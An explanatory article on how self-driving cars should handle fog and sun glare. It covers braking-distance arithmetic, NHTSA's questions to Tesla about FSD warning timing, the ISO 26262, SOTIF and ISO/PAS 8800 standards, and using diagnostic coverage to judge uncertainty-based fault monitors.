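A car travelling at 65 mph on a wet road needs about 138 m of hard braking to slow to 30 mph, plus 29 m if it takes one second to react. It must therefore recognise a fog bank from at least 167 m away to enter it at 30 mph. A camera may well be able to do this in daylight, but sun glare can appear without warning when the car comes over a hill.

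NHTSA has asked Tesla how long each step of its warning process takes, starting when fog or glare first comes into view. The steps are recognising the fog or glare, alerting the driver and switching FSD off. In the example at 65 mph with a three-second takeover, the driver needs the alert nine seconds before the obstacle. If the system takes two seconds to recognise the fog and another second to issue the alert, the fog must come into view at least 12 seconds, or 349 m, before the obstacle.

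The right response also depends on how reliable the warning is. Slowing down slightly has little downside, so a car can do it even when the warning is uncertain. A handover requires more from the driver, and drivers may learn to ignore handover requests after too many false alarms. Stopping in the lane is riskier still in fog, because the driver behind may not see the stopped car in time. It therefore makes sense for the car to slow down early and use the extra time to confirm the problem, ask the driver to take over or find a safe place to stop.

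### What safety engineers ask of an uncertainty estimate

ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a software error. But fog can make a camera detector miss a pedestrian even when nothing is broken. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers this kind of hazard. Manufacturers that follow it are expected to identify the conditions that trigger the hazard, evaluate the risk and reduce it, for instance by improving the sensors or restricting where the system may operate. They are also expected to keep watching for new hazards after the cars are on the road.

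ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for AI components, including their training data and safety during operation. A manufacturer may need to warn drivers during the drive as well as collect fleet data after release. Neither document appears to require a particular uncertainty estimate or a minimum share of missed objects that a monitor must catch.

Researchers often justify uncertainty estimates by their importance for safety, but Aravantinos and Schlicht (2020), in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, object that they rarely explain the connection. A neural network can't be safe by itself, because safety depends on the whole car and how it responds to errors. Aravantinos and Schlicht suggest treating an uncertainty estimate as one possible way to detect faults while driving. Engineers would then proceed as follows:

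1. List the specific faults that could be dangerous. "Missed object" is too broad, so they would separate a missed pedestrian from a missed bicycle, and a heading that is wrong by 5 degrees from one that is wrong by 10.
2. Design a way to detect each fault, for example by setting a limit on the uncertainty.
3. Decide how the car will react when it detects the fault.
4. Measure the diagnostic coverage, which is the share of these faults that the method detects.

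This approach avoids the difficult question of what an uncertainty value means. If a detector gives a pedestrian an uncertainty of 0.3, there is usually no true value to compare it with. Running several versions of the network doesn't provide one, because the outputs still come from networks whose reliability is in doubt. But engineers can count how often the uncertainty exceeded the limit when the detector missed a pedestrian.

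Diagnostic coverage is more useful than calibration for deciding whether a monitor is good enough, but engineers must also measure false alarms, because a monitor that warns constantly has a coverage of 100%. They also need a separate coverage figure for each kind of weather. Suppose a monitor flags 855 of the 900 pedestrians that the perception system misses in clear weather, but only 20 of the 100 it misses in fog. The monitor's overall coverage is 87.5%, even though its coverage in fog is only 20%.

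Aravantinos and Schlicht compare a network's errors to random hardware failures, because a small shift in a pedestrian's position in the image can unpredictably change the result. The comparison is less convincing in bad weather, because fog can make a detector miss the same pedestrian in every frame until the car is close, while a random error may disappear in the next frame. Fog can also affect several sensors at once, so a second sensor helps less than it would against random failures.
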